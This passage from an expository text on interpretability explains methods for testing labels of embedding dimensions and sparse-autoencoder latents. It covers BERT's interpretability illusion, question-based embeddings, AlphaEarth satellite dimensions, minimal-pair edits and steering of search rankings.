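Studies of related tasks found more disagreement. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), language models rated how well summaries of themes matched the underlying text. Their ratings were closer to one another's than to people's, and they sometimes rated a theme "completely aligned" when people had found details that didn't fit. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 rated how closely the words of a topic were related. It gave a topic about parsing 2.8 and 3 out of 3 under two versions of the prompt, although people agreed relatively poorly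 about how to interpret that topic.

A language model can replace people in some tests, especially those that compare many dimensions, if the analyst first checks a sample of its answers against human answers. But a model that agrees perfectly with people will also make the same mistakes they do.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that people can see a clear pattern in a dimension's top examples and still be wrong about the dimension. They represented each of 624,712 sentences as a single vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, so their evidence concerns sentence embeddings, although this version of BERT had no extra training to give similar sentences similar vectors.

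The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For neuron 221, one coordinate of the vector, the top sentences in three of the collections suggested three different labels.

| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | They asked what a song meant |
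| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and reported an event |
| Novels | A character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of them shared. Each set contained either the top-scoring sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-scoring sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

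| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. When annotators saw a pattern, it covered about seven of the ten top sentences on average, compared with five of ten random sentences. But each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. People also found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern is no evidence that an original coordinate is a better axis than an arbitrary one.

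Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators themselves. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction, while another recorded 1.6.

### Why every collection has its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the shape of the embedding space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to include a cluster with a shared topic, even if that topic has nothing to do with the direction as a whole.

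A two-dimensional example shows how this works.

| Group of texts | Collection | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Travel news | (3, 5) |
| Hotels | Travel news | (1, 5) |
| Divorces | Court reports | (2, −5) |
| Frauds | Court reports | (0, −5) |

The first coordinate is highest for stories about delays in the travel news and for stories about divorces in the court reports. An explainer could write a clear label from either collection, but neither label would describe what the coordinate measures across both.

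To test this explanation, the researchers compared how similar a direction's top sentences are to each other with how similar each one is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The average overlap between the two distributions was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The difference is statistically clear, but both figures are small. They support local clusters as a cause of the patterns better than they support the paper's claim that clusters are the main cause.

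Unusual sentences also appear disproportionately often among the top-ranked examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. However, removing the most distant 10% did not eliminate the illusion.

Some neurons were consistently related to particular words. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs. It did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relations found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

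### Labelling again on a second corpus

If a label is true of a dimension in general, it should predict the dimension's values in any collection where they vary. An analyst can test this by labelling the dimension again from a different corpus, without showing the explainer the first label, and scoring both labels on new texts from both corpora. The scores for latent 4071, the invented latent for delays and cancellations, might be as follows.

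| Label | Travel news | Court reports |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or cancelled journeys | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Postponed trials | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Scheduled events delayed or cancelled | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Labels from two corpora may disagree because each is too narrow, in which case a broader label would cover both. An analyst who finds a broader label needs to test it on a third corpus, because a vague enough description can cover any two sets of examples. For BERT's neuron 221, however, no obvious property unites song meanings, dates and objects taken from pockets. In such a case, the analyst should either report that the dimension has no single label or limit each label to its own corpus.

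She also has to compare the dimension's values in the two corpora. Every corpus has ten top texts for a raw coordinate, even if the coordinate takes only middling values there. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of corpora. If no text in the second corpus reaches the values the first label was based on, a new pattern there doesn't refute that label.

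A label that names a correlated property, such as apologies, can still pass if the two properties occur together in both corpora.

### When approval is evidence

In perhaps the most common human evaluation, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, raters see the inputs with the highest values and judge whether the label describes them. The score is the share of top inputs that fit, or recall at the top of the range. For latent 4071, the labels "Travel" and "English sentences" would both score 100%. A high score is evidence that a label is plausible and covers the top examples, but raters who see no inactive texts can't tell whether the label is too broad. Ratings of film descriptions have a similar weakness if raters can't compare the description with what the embedding contains.

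*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings to estimate whether a label describes the values of a neuron in an image model across all inputs. Because raters make mistakes, the researchers also developed a statistical method for combining ratings, which reduced the number they needed about fivefold.

Human judgement is better evidence of faithfulness when people must use the description to predict something they can't see. Simhi and Markovitch gave three graduate students the three Wikipedia categories closest to a text's embedding, but not the text. The students chose which of two classes the text belonged to, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the prediction of a classifier trained on the embeddings.

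For three of the four datasets, the test used ten texts that the classifier had got right and ten that it had got wrong. A person who always knew the true class would therefore agree with the classifier only half the time. To do better, the students needed descriptions that also pointed towards the classifier's mistakes. The students agreed with one type of classifier on 85% of texts from one news dataset, 80% from another, and 65% from both medical abstracts and Yahoo questions. With 20 texts, guessing gives at least 65% agreement about 13% of the time, so only the two news results are clearly better than guessing. Even those might not be due to the descriptions, because an article that mixes two topics could mislead the classifier and the students in the same way.

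### A blind choice between two labels

An analyst can test a single dimension's label by showing a judge two groups of texts. The dimension is active on one group and inactive on the other, and the analyst tells the judge which is which. The judge then chooses between two labels, one written for this dimension and one for a different dimension, without being told where the labels came from. A judge who guesses will be right half the time. The active texts should cover the dimension's whole activation range, and the explainer must not have seen any of the texts.

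A judge may choose a label because it sounds better. To keep this from affecting the score, the analyst shows the judge the same two labels for each of the two dimensions they came from. A judge who picks the same label both times because of its wording will then be right once and wrong once.

The rival label should come from a similar dimension, as in the harder version of the shuffling test. Judges also need the option to answer "neither", since the better of two labels may still be false. Some questions should offer two labels from other dimensions, to test whether judges choose it.

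With 100 dimensions, a judge who guessed would choose correctly 59 or more times in about 4% of tests. If several people judge each dimension, the analyst should count their majority choice as one result, because they all see the same texts and labels. As with shuffled labels, the result applies to the labels as a group. To judge one label, the analyst needs several sets of texts for the same dimension.

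Topic modelling has a precedent for this kind of test. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) found that extensive validation of topic models was increasingly rare, or at least seldom reported, and refined Chang and colleagues' method for social scientists in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*. The manual for the related software, on the R Project site, lists "Label Intrusion" and "Optimal Label" tasks alongside word intrusion.

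The same design can compare two labels for one dimension, but only if some of the texts fit one label and not the other.

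## Dimensions whose meaning is known in advance or can be measured independently

If an analyst already knows what a dimension responds to, she can compare its label with the right answer. She can then distinguish between two labels that fit the same texts, which neither a prediction test nor a human judge reading those texts can do. The label "Apologies to passengers" scored well on latent 4071, but anyone who knew that the latent responds to delays and cancellations would mark it wrong.

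The dimensions of ordinary embeddings don't come with known meanings to check descriptions against, so researchers have to build in the meanings themselves or study embeddings of things that have been measured with other instruments.

### Planting a meaning

An analyst can plant a meaning by picking a phrase such as "postponed events" and using each text's similarity to that phrase as the dimension's value. The explainer sees the texts and values but not the phrase, and writes a label. The analyst then checks whether the label means the same thing as the phrase. She can repeat this for many phrases and report the recovery rate, the share of planted meanings that the explainer found.

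Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested their labelling method, SASC, on synthetic text modules of this kind. FIND (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of functions with known descriptions. A language model can test each function on inputs it chooses before describing it. The models often described a function's general behaviour correctly but missed local details. A similar mistake would be to label a latent "animals" without noticing that it stays at zero on texts about dogs.

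A recovery rate measures how often an explainer finds the right meaning, not whether any particular label is correct. If an explainer recovers 80 of 100 planted meanings, its true rate for such meanings is probably between 72% and 88%. Its rate for real dimensions is likely to be lower, because every planted meaning fits into a phrase, while a real dimension may respond to several unrelated things or to something that has no name.

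The rate also depends on how strictly the analyst marks the labels. One analyst might accept "travel disruption" as a label for "delayed or cancelled journeys", while another might reject it. One way to settle this is to plant closely related meanings, such as delays and apologies, and accept a label only if it is closer in meaning to its own phrase than to the phrase for the related meaning.

### Embeddings built from questions

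Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, avoid the labelling problem by choosing the meanings first. Each dimension is a language model's answer to a yes/no question, such as "Does the input mention time?" With $m$ questions, the embedding of a text $x$ is

$$e(x) = [a_1(x), \dots, a_m(x)], \qquad a_i(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

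where $f_i(x)$ is the estimated probability that the answer to question $i$ is yes, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the questions are whether a text reports a delay, mentions a boat and discusses money, a report of a late ferry becomes (1, 1, 0).

The choice of questions depends on the task. Benara and colleagues wanted to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories. They had GPT-4 write 674 questions in response to six prompts, some of which asked it to use its knowledge of neuroscience or to summarise extracts from the stories. They then used statistical selection to drop questions that added little to the predictions.

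The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity, 5% higher than with BERT's vectors and 7% lower than with the best Llama model's. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to outperform a 985-dimensional embedding that neuroscientists had designed for this task.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) say in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that questions written this way are often too general. Their method, CQG-MBQA, first sorts a large collection of texts into clusters. A language model then reads texts from one cluster, similar texts from neighbouring clusters and some texts from elsewhere, and writes questions that should get a "yes" only for the first group.

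Sun and colleagues illustrate this with whales and dolphins. The answer to "Does it live in water?" would also be "yes" for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" would also be "yes" for giraffes. A question about using echolocation to navigate and hunt separates whales and dolphins from sharks and giraffes.

The language model then answers each question for a new sample of texts, and the question receives a score:

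$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{"yes" answers inside the cluster}}{\text{texts inside the cluster}} - \frac{\text{"yes" answers outside it}}{\text{texts outside it}}$$

The method keeps the best questions from each cluster and drops near-duplicates. This leaves nearly 10,000 questions, far more than anyone can read.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, reduce the reading by arranging questions in levels. They split 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each of those into five, and repeat the split twice more. The second level has 861 questions, the third has 3,462 and the fourth has 13,914. They calculate each question's quality score from only five texts inside the cluster and five outside it, so a single answer can change the score by 0.2.

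Each specific question is linked to a more general one, and a "yes" to the first should imply a "yes" to the second. For example, a reader might see "Is the text about transport?" in place of "Does the text mention a cancelled ferry?" The third level gave the best balance between performance and the number of questions to read. But the similarity between two texts is still calculated from the specific questions, so an explanation that uses the general ones is shorter but less exact.

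### Accuracy against ordinary embeddings

In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) compared several embeddings on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The scores below are average rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AnglE (ordinary embedding) | 1,024 | 85.93 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.82 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (ordinary embedding) | 1,536 | 82.31 |
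| Questions, method of Sun and colleagues | 9,614 | 77.60 |
| Questions, method of Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.20 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.22 |

Contrastive questions close much of the gap, but they still score about 8 points below the best ordinary embedding. LDIR does better by giving up yes/no answers. Each of its dimensions is the cosine similarity between the text and one of 500 reference texts, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Each dimension is therefore exactly defined, but a reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.83 what the text and the reference text have in common.

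### When the answer is wrong

The question defines what a dimension should mean, so errors can come only from wrong answers. For example, the answer to "Does the text report a delay?" should be "no" for the text "Passengers feared delays, but every train ran on time." If the model often outputs "yes" for such texts, the dimension records whether a text mentions delays instead. An analyst can measure this error directly with texts whose answers people have already agreed on. Benara and colleagues did this with 54 classification datasets and found that the language models were fairly accurate on average.

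Cheaper ways of answering the questions can add errors. Sun and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000. They instead train small classifiers to imitate the language model's answers, which reduces the cost to $41.

The classifiers reproduce 96% of the language model's answers, but this doesn't measure whether those answers are correct. In an embedding with 9,614 questions, a 4% disagreement rate means that about 385 answers per text differ from the model's. The 96% figure may also overstate how well the classifiers perform, because the questions are meant to get a "no" for most texts.

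Good performance on a task doesn't show that the answers are right either. Benara and colleagues also trained a less compute-intensive model to imitate the original answers, and it matched 88.5% of them. About 78 of the 674 answers for each short extract therefore differed, yet the average correlation with brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111.

A threshold that improves performance can also make the answers less accurate. Oda and colleagues got the best results with $\tau$ around 0.3, so a dimension can record "yes" when the classifier puts the probability of "yes" at only 35%. They warn that if the threshold is too low, people may disagree with many of the "yes" answers.

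Even with perfect answers, a question-based embedding replaces the opaque embedding without explaining it. Sun and colleagues' classifiers take an ordinary embedding as input, so their success shows that the whole vector contains information about the questions, but it doesn't show what any single coordinate encodes.

However, these embeddings could be an easy source of planted meanings for testing explainers. The analyst would hide a dimension's question from the explainer, show it texts with "yes" and "no" answers, and compare its label with the question. She would need to check the answers first, because if they were wrong, an explainer could describe the dimension correctly and still be marked wrong.

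### Two plausible labels for one satellite dimension

AlphaEarth, a model from Google, summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as an embedding of 64 numbers. To check what each dimension represents, researchers can compare it with maps and satellite measurements of vegetation, crops and elevation, which are available for many of the same squares.

El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, did this for farmland in Morocco. Two of their measurements were a moisture index and a bare-soil index, both calculated from reflected light:

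$$\text{moisture} = \frac{N-S}{N+S}, \qquad \text{bare soil} = \frac{(S+R)-(N+B)}{(S+R)+(N+B)}$$

Here $N$ is near-infrared light, $S$ is short-wave infrared, $R$ is red and $B$ is blue. Dimension A38 had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the moisture index and 0.68 with the bare-soil index.

An explainer given only the fields with high values on A38 could reasonably label it "dry land" or "bare soil". Either label would look right on its own and predict A38 fairly well on new fields. The two indices tend to move in opposite directions because near-infrared light raises the first and lowers the second, while short-wave infrared does the reverse. The invented fields below show this pattern.

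| Field | $N$ | $S$ | $R$ | $B$ | Moisture | Bare soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated crop | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| Dry ploughed field | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.21 |

To compare the labels, the analyst can use a partial correlation, which measures how closely A38 follows one index after allowing for the other. If $r_{AM}$ is A38's correlation with moisture, $r_{AB}$ its correlation with bare soil and $r_{MB}$ the correlation between the two indices, then

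$$r_{AM\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AM} - r_{AB}\,r_{MB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{MB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the two indices have a correlation of −0.9. A38's partial correlation is then −0.34 with moisture and only 0.11 with bare soil, which favours the moisture label. If the indices have a correlation of −0.75, the partial correlations are −0.43 and 0.31, and neither label is enough alone. A38's correlations with the two indices are therefore not enough to choose between the labels. The analyst could also look for fields where the labels predict different values for A38, such as freshly watered bare soil or a dry standing crop.

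Neither label would fully describe A38. Its correlation of −0.72 with the moisture index means that the index accounts for only about half the variation in how fields rank on A38 (−0.72 squared is 0.52). A linear model that used all 64 dimensions explained 93% of the variance in the moisture index and 92% in the bare-soil index on fields held out from training. The embedding clearly contains information about moisture, but no single dimension is reserved for it. El Moussaoui and colleagues warn against reading the correlations as the unique meanings of individual dimensions.

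Measurements can also show which properties a description of the whole vector should leave out. The same method explained at most 23% of the variance in when a field's greenness peaked. A claim that an embedding represents "fields that are greenest in March" would therefore need much stronger evidence than a claim about average greenness.

### A few useful dimensions

Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, ran more than 130,000 experiments on land cover. In each experiment, they picked a region and trained a classifier to separate one of 11 types of land cover, such as cropland, from the others. They ranked the 64 dimensions by how much the classifier relied on them, then retrained it on the top dimension alone, the top two, and so on up to 30. Depending on the type of land cover, 2 to 12 dimensions were enough to reach 98% of the performance with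 all 64.

Those few dimensions cannot necessarily be named after the land they identify, because each experiment ranked the dimensions separately and the most useful ones could differ between regions. If two dimensions contain much the same information, a classifier may also rely on one and make little use of the other.

The rankings show the danger of naming a dimension after one match. The second of the 64 dimensions was among the two most important in 10.9% of the experiments on built-up land and 9.8% of those on water, compared with the 3.1% expected for a dimension chosen at random. Labeling it "buildings" based on the first result would leave out its importance for water.

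The reference map is imperfect too. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues chose one that was not part of AlphaEarth's training data, but it was made from Sentinel satellite images, which AlphaEarth also uses. The map and the embedding could therefore share some errors, for instance where clouds often hide the ground.

### Most dimensions match many concepts

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used more maps to measure how mixed the dimensions are. They sorted the classes on 14 maps into 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. They counted a dimension as aligned with a group if its values separated at least one class in that group from other land with an AUROC of at least 0.65, whether the class had high or low values. The median AlphaEarth dimension was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups.

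They then trained an SAE on the embeddings, and 88% of its latents were aligned with at most one group. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the 88% includes the 80% of latents that were aligned with none, and the figure was 89% in a control whose decoder directions were random and fixed.

The measure favours any latent that is rarely active. If a latent is active on a share $p$ of a concept's pixels and nowhere else, then

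$$\text{AUROC} = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

so it needs to be active on 30% of the concept's pixels to reach 0.65. The average latent was active on only 1.6% of all pixels. A latent for one kind of tropical forest could therefore have a clear meaning and still not count as aligned with "trees". The low counts show that the latents are specific, but not that the SAE has found meaningful concepts.

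The known variables may also not include what a dimension represents. In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) compared AlphaEarth with elevation and nine types of land cover at 100 places in the United Kingdom. Together, these explained on average 46% of the variance in the embedding.

One dimension had high values on water and on the northern edges of woods, and low values on the southern edges of woods. The researchers found this pattern by averaging the land-cover maps around each pixel, giving more weight to pixels with high values on the dimension. A simple correlation with tree cover could fail to show it, because the northern and southern edges would tend to cancel out. The label "water" would fit some of the highest values but not those on the woodland edges.

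### Using change to separate correlated properties

Changes in land over time help to separate properties that usually occur together. For example, a latent that is active on burned forest in California might respond to the burning or to the dry slopes where fires are common. The slopes were there before the fire, so a latent for burned land should become active only after the fire.

In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) used this test on AlphaEarth and Tessera, another satellite embedding. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, selected groups of latents using some of the recorded events, and tested the groups on the rest. Using these groups, they placed 85% of fires, clearings and other disturbances in the expected period. For logging in Europe, they placed 83% correctly, compared with 30% using random groups of the same size.

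Crop rotation provides an even cleaner comparison, because the crop changes while the field stays in the same place. On a tile of Iowa farmland, some pixels switched from corn in 2020 to soy in 2021. One latent was active on 82% of these pixels in 2020 and 5% in 2021. A latent that responded to the soil or the slope would not have changed like this.

For that latent, the label "corn" has a recall of 0.91, since 91% of the active pixels were corn, and a precision of about 0.81. By contrast, one original dimension had mostly corn at its low end and mostly developed land at its high end.

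Storms, bark beetles and logging all remove the tree canopy, and in the same study the latents for these events largely overlapped. "Loss of tree cover" would be a fair label for many of these latents, but "bark-beetle damage" would be too specific about the cause.

### Language models and satellite dimensions

Benson and colleagues say that automatic labelling by language models is not yet established for satellite embeddings. A language model can label a text latent by reading the texts that activate it, but to interpret a pixel it needs maps or images of what is on the ground. They suggest that models trained on both satellite images and text could do this labelling in future.

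Language models already work with measured descriptions of AlphaEarth's dimensions. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) builds on a dictionary that links each dimension to properties such as temperature or vegetation. Rahman had made the dictionary by statistically comparing the dimensions with environmental records for the United States. In the newer study, a language model answers questions about places after retrieving similar embeddings and their records. A language-model judge gave its answers an average of 3.79 out of 5, compared with 3.03 without retrieval. These scores do not show whether the dictionary is accurate, because retrieving similar places can improve an answer even if its descriptions of the dimensions are wrong.

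Rahman and colleagues also found evidence that such a dictionary may not hold locally. They fitted linear models to find the direction that best predicted each property, such as rainfall, first across the whole country, then within five regions and around 500 individual places. The directions changed substantially from one area to another. Some of the change around individual places may be noise, since each of those models estimated 64 weights from only 100 neighbouring examples. But if the rest is real, a dimension that tracks rainfall across the country may not track it within one valley.

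## Changing the text or the vector to test a label

The switch from corn to soy was informative because the crop changed while the field stayed the same. With text, an analyst can make such changes herself. She can test a claim about inputs by editing a text and checking whether the dimension's value changes, and a claim about effects by editing the vector and checking how the search results change.

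### Editing one property of a text

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property a label names. Suppose a dimension is high for hospital reports, and an explainer labels it "medical text". Hospital reports also contain many Latin words, so the label "text with Latin words" would fit them too. Replacing "femur" with "thigh bone" distinguishes between the labels, because the sentence is still medical but no longer contains a Latin word. A second pair makes the same change in a sentence that isn't medical.

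| | With a Latin word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | She broke her femur on Monday: 6 | She broke her thigh bone on Monday: 1 |
| Legal | She signed the affidavit on Monday: 5 | She signed the sworn statement on Monday: 0 |

Removing the Latin word lowers the value by 5 in both rows, while changing the subject from medicine to law lowers it by only 1, so "text with Latin words" is the better label.

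Suppose a dimension is labeled "Latin words" and its value falls when "femur" is replaced with "thigh bone". The label may still be wrong, because "femur" is also more technical. The analyst therefore needs another pair, such as "She updated the firmware" and "She updated the program", in which one word is more technical but neither is Latin. She also needs to know how much the value moves after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing Monday to Tuesday, because almost any edit moves a raw coordinate slightly. If the value falls in ten out of ten independent pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, since ten coin tosses all come up heads only once in 1,024 attempts.

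Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest latent values and set the rest to zero. If an edit introduces a new subject, the latents for that subject can displace another latent, which then drops to zero even though the text still has the property it responds to. The analyst can avoid mistaking this for evidence against the label by comparing the latent's values before the SAE sets the smaller ones to zero.

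Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained an SAE on the embeddings of BGE, a model that matches queries with documents. One of the most active latents for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees had the label "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The passage mentions issues that couples resolved "out of court", so the latent may respond to the word "court" in any sense. Replacing "out of court" with "without a judge" would create a minimal pair to test this, as would replacing "tennis court" with "tennis match" in a text about sport.

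An analyst can't always change only one property of a text. For example, "The ferry left an hour late, and the company apologised" activates latent 4071, the invented latent for delays and cancellations. She can easily delete the apology. But if she changes "an hour late" to "on time", the company is apologising for nothing, and the embedding model may respond to that oddity. She could make the company apologise for a cold meal, but that would add a meal to the text. The best she can do is use many pairs of texts whose unwanted changes differ.

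### Writing new texts that fit the label

Researchers can also test a label on newly written texts. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The label's precision was the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. To measure its recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% to be valid. Most of the mistakes concerned labels about spelling, which they checked with a program instead.

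The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired the same labels with random neurons, so the labels did contain information about their own neurons. But they had errors that a reader would not expect.

| Label | Sentence that fits and activates the neuron | Sentence that fits but doesn't | Sentence that activates it but doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | A music class every Wednesday | Thursday is for groceries | The Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia |
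| Colour-related words | A violet and pink sky | A garden in shades of magenta | A woman opens a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | They blamed themselves | She prepared herself | She twists a doorknob |

Newly written texts can include cases that are rare in the corpus or missing from it, such as a postponed trial for the label "delays". But a language model asked for sentences about delays may write twenty about trains and flights, so the researcher should also ask for unusual cases.

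A label's wording can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that people disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and that explanations often need further explanation. An analyst has to decide what the label means before she writes the test texts, or she may interpret it in whichever way gives it the better score.

If a text fits the label but doesn't activate the dimension, the label may be too broad, or the dimension may fail to activate on some texts of the kind that usually activate it, as in absorption. To find out which, the analyst can have a language model write new texts that resemble the active ones, without showing it the label. If the dimension is active on 19 of 20 such texts but on only 10 of 20 written from the label, the analyst needs a better label. If it is active on only 10 of 20 in both cases, rewording the label is unlikely to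 help much.

An ordinary detection test can fail to show that a dimension doesn't respond to some texts that fit its label. The test's active texts are ones the dimension is already known to respond to, and few of its random inactive texts will fit the label. A dimension that misses half of all texts about delays could therefore get a nearly perfect score.

### What an edited query does to a ranking

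To test effects, the analyst changes the vector itself. For a search engine that ranks documents by dot product, she can calculate the result in advance. Let $q$ be the query's vector, $h$ a document's vector and $v$ the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction. Raising the latent by $\delta$ in the query changes the document's score to

$$(q + \delta v)\cdot h = q\cdot h + \delta\,(v\cdot h)$$

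so the document gains $\delta$ times its own dot product with the latent's direction. The example below uses invented numbers for latent 4071 and a query about trains to Lisbon.

| Document | Original score | $v \cdot h$ | Score at $\delta = 0.3$ | Score at $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.85 |
| Report of late trains | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Complaint about a cold meal | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.765 | 1.01 |

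A small increase in latent 4071 moves the report of late trains to the top, as expected from the label "delayed or cancelled". A larger increase also moves the complaint above the timetable, although the latent is zero on the complaint. This can happen because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent, while the decoder direction determines which documents rise. A label can therefore describe the activating texts correctly but be wrong about which documents will rise.

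As $\delta$ grows, the original query matters less, until every query returns the same documents. Cosine similarity gives the same order if all the document vectors have length 1, because dividing by the query's length scales every score equally.

### Steering a search

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and colleagues tested whether labels predict such changes. They retrieved the ten closest papers for each of 50 realistic research queries in astrophysics and 50 in machine learning. For each query, they set one of its active latents to zero, raised an unrelated latent to a value between 0 and 5, and searched again. A language model compared the two lists of papers and picked, from five options, the latent that had gone up or down.

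As a baseline, another language model made the same change by rewriting the query in words. O'Neill and colleagues measured how far each method moved the query by the cosine between its old and new vectors. At a cosine of 0.75, editing the latents gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting. They also changed whole families of related latents together. This was about as accurate as changing single latents, but it outperformed rewriting only when they lowered the latents' values. They suggest that removing a concept requires removing all its variants, while adding one doesn't require adding them all.

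The experiment is good evidence that some labels describe effects on search. However, the researchers used only latents whose labels scored above 0.9 on both F1 and correlation in the earlier prediction test. That test used three active and three inactive abstracts, and a single mistake lowers F1 to 0.86 or less, so every label in the experiment had classified all six correctly. The results don't show how lower-scoring labels would have done. As with shuffled labels, a choice between five options may be too easy if the four wrong options are about unrelated subjects.

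Kang and colleagues measured whether relevant documents moved up using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. In one experiment, they took the latent with the highest value in each query and raised its value in the documents already known to be relevant. At the largest increase, the mean reciprocal rank reached 1.0, the maximum. This shows that latents can affect the ranking, but it doesn't test the labels, because they weren't used to choose the latent or judge the result.

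When they instead raised a latent in the query, the results improved at first, then got worse once the increase reached about double the latents' typical values. They suggest that a strong edit may break the reconstructed embedding. A simpler explanation, based on the formula above, is that the added direction eventually outweighs everything else in the query.

Kang and colleagues tested labels in a few case studies. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", raising a latent labelled "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" increased the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Raising one labelled "growth, improvement, learning, strategy, development" increased the number about learning from three to five. Both changes fit the labels, but together they add only three documents for one query. Kang and colleagues call the relationship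 between latents and search results correlational. That seems too cautious about the latents, since changing them changed the ranking, but it is a fair description of the labels, because other concepts in the same direction could have caused the change.

### Separating the edit from the SAE's own errors

Passing a vector through an SAE changes it even if nobody edits a latent. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) measured the effect on SimLM, another search model. The mean reciprocal rank, counting only the top ten results, fell from 0.411 with the original vectors to 0.371 with reconstructions from 128 active latents and 0.328 with 32. An analyst who compares the original results with those from an edited reconstruction will therefore see changes that her edit did not cause.

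The remedy is to add the reconstruction error back. If $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction from the original latents and $\hat h(z')$ the one after the edit, the edited vector is

$$h' = \hat h(z') + \big(h - \hat h(z)\big) = h + (z'_i - z_i)\,v_i$$

where $i$ is the edited latent. The error cancels out, and only the intended change remains.

Park and colleagues tested whether labels help people predict a ranking, rather than editing single latents. Six graduate students saw a query, two passages and the labels of the active latents, and chose the passage they thought SimLM had ranked higher. They were right more than 90% of the time. But the students could also have chosen the better answer by reading the passages, and Park and colleagues report no score for people who saw the passages without the labels.

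In one case study by Park and colleagues, SimLM was given the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". It ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the first 1,000 results. They blame the error on a latent that the query and the wrong passage shared, labelled "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle". Setting that latent to zero in the query would test their explanation. If the wrong passage stayed near the top, the latent could not be the main cause. The label also looks too narrow, since neither the query nor the passage mentions stress or lifestyle.

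### Turning an edited vector back into text

A ranking shows an edit's effect only on documents already in the collection. If the embedding model has a matching decoder, the analyst can decode the edited vector into a new sentence and see what else changed.

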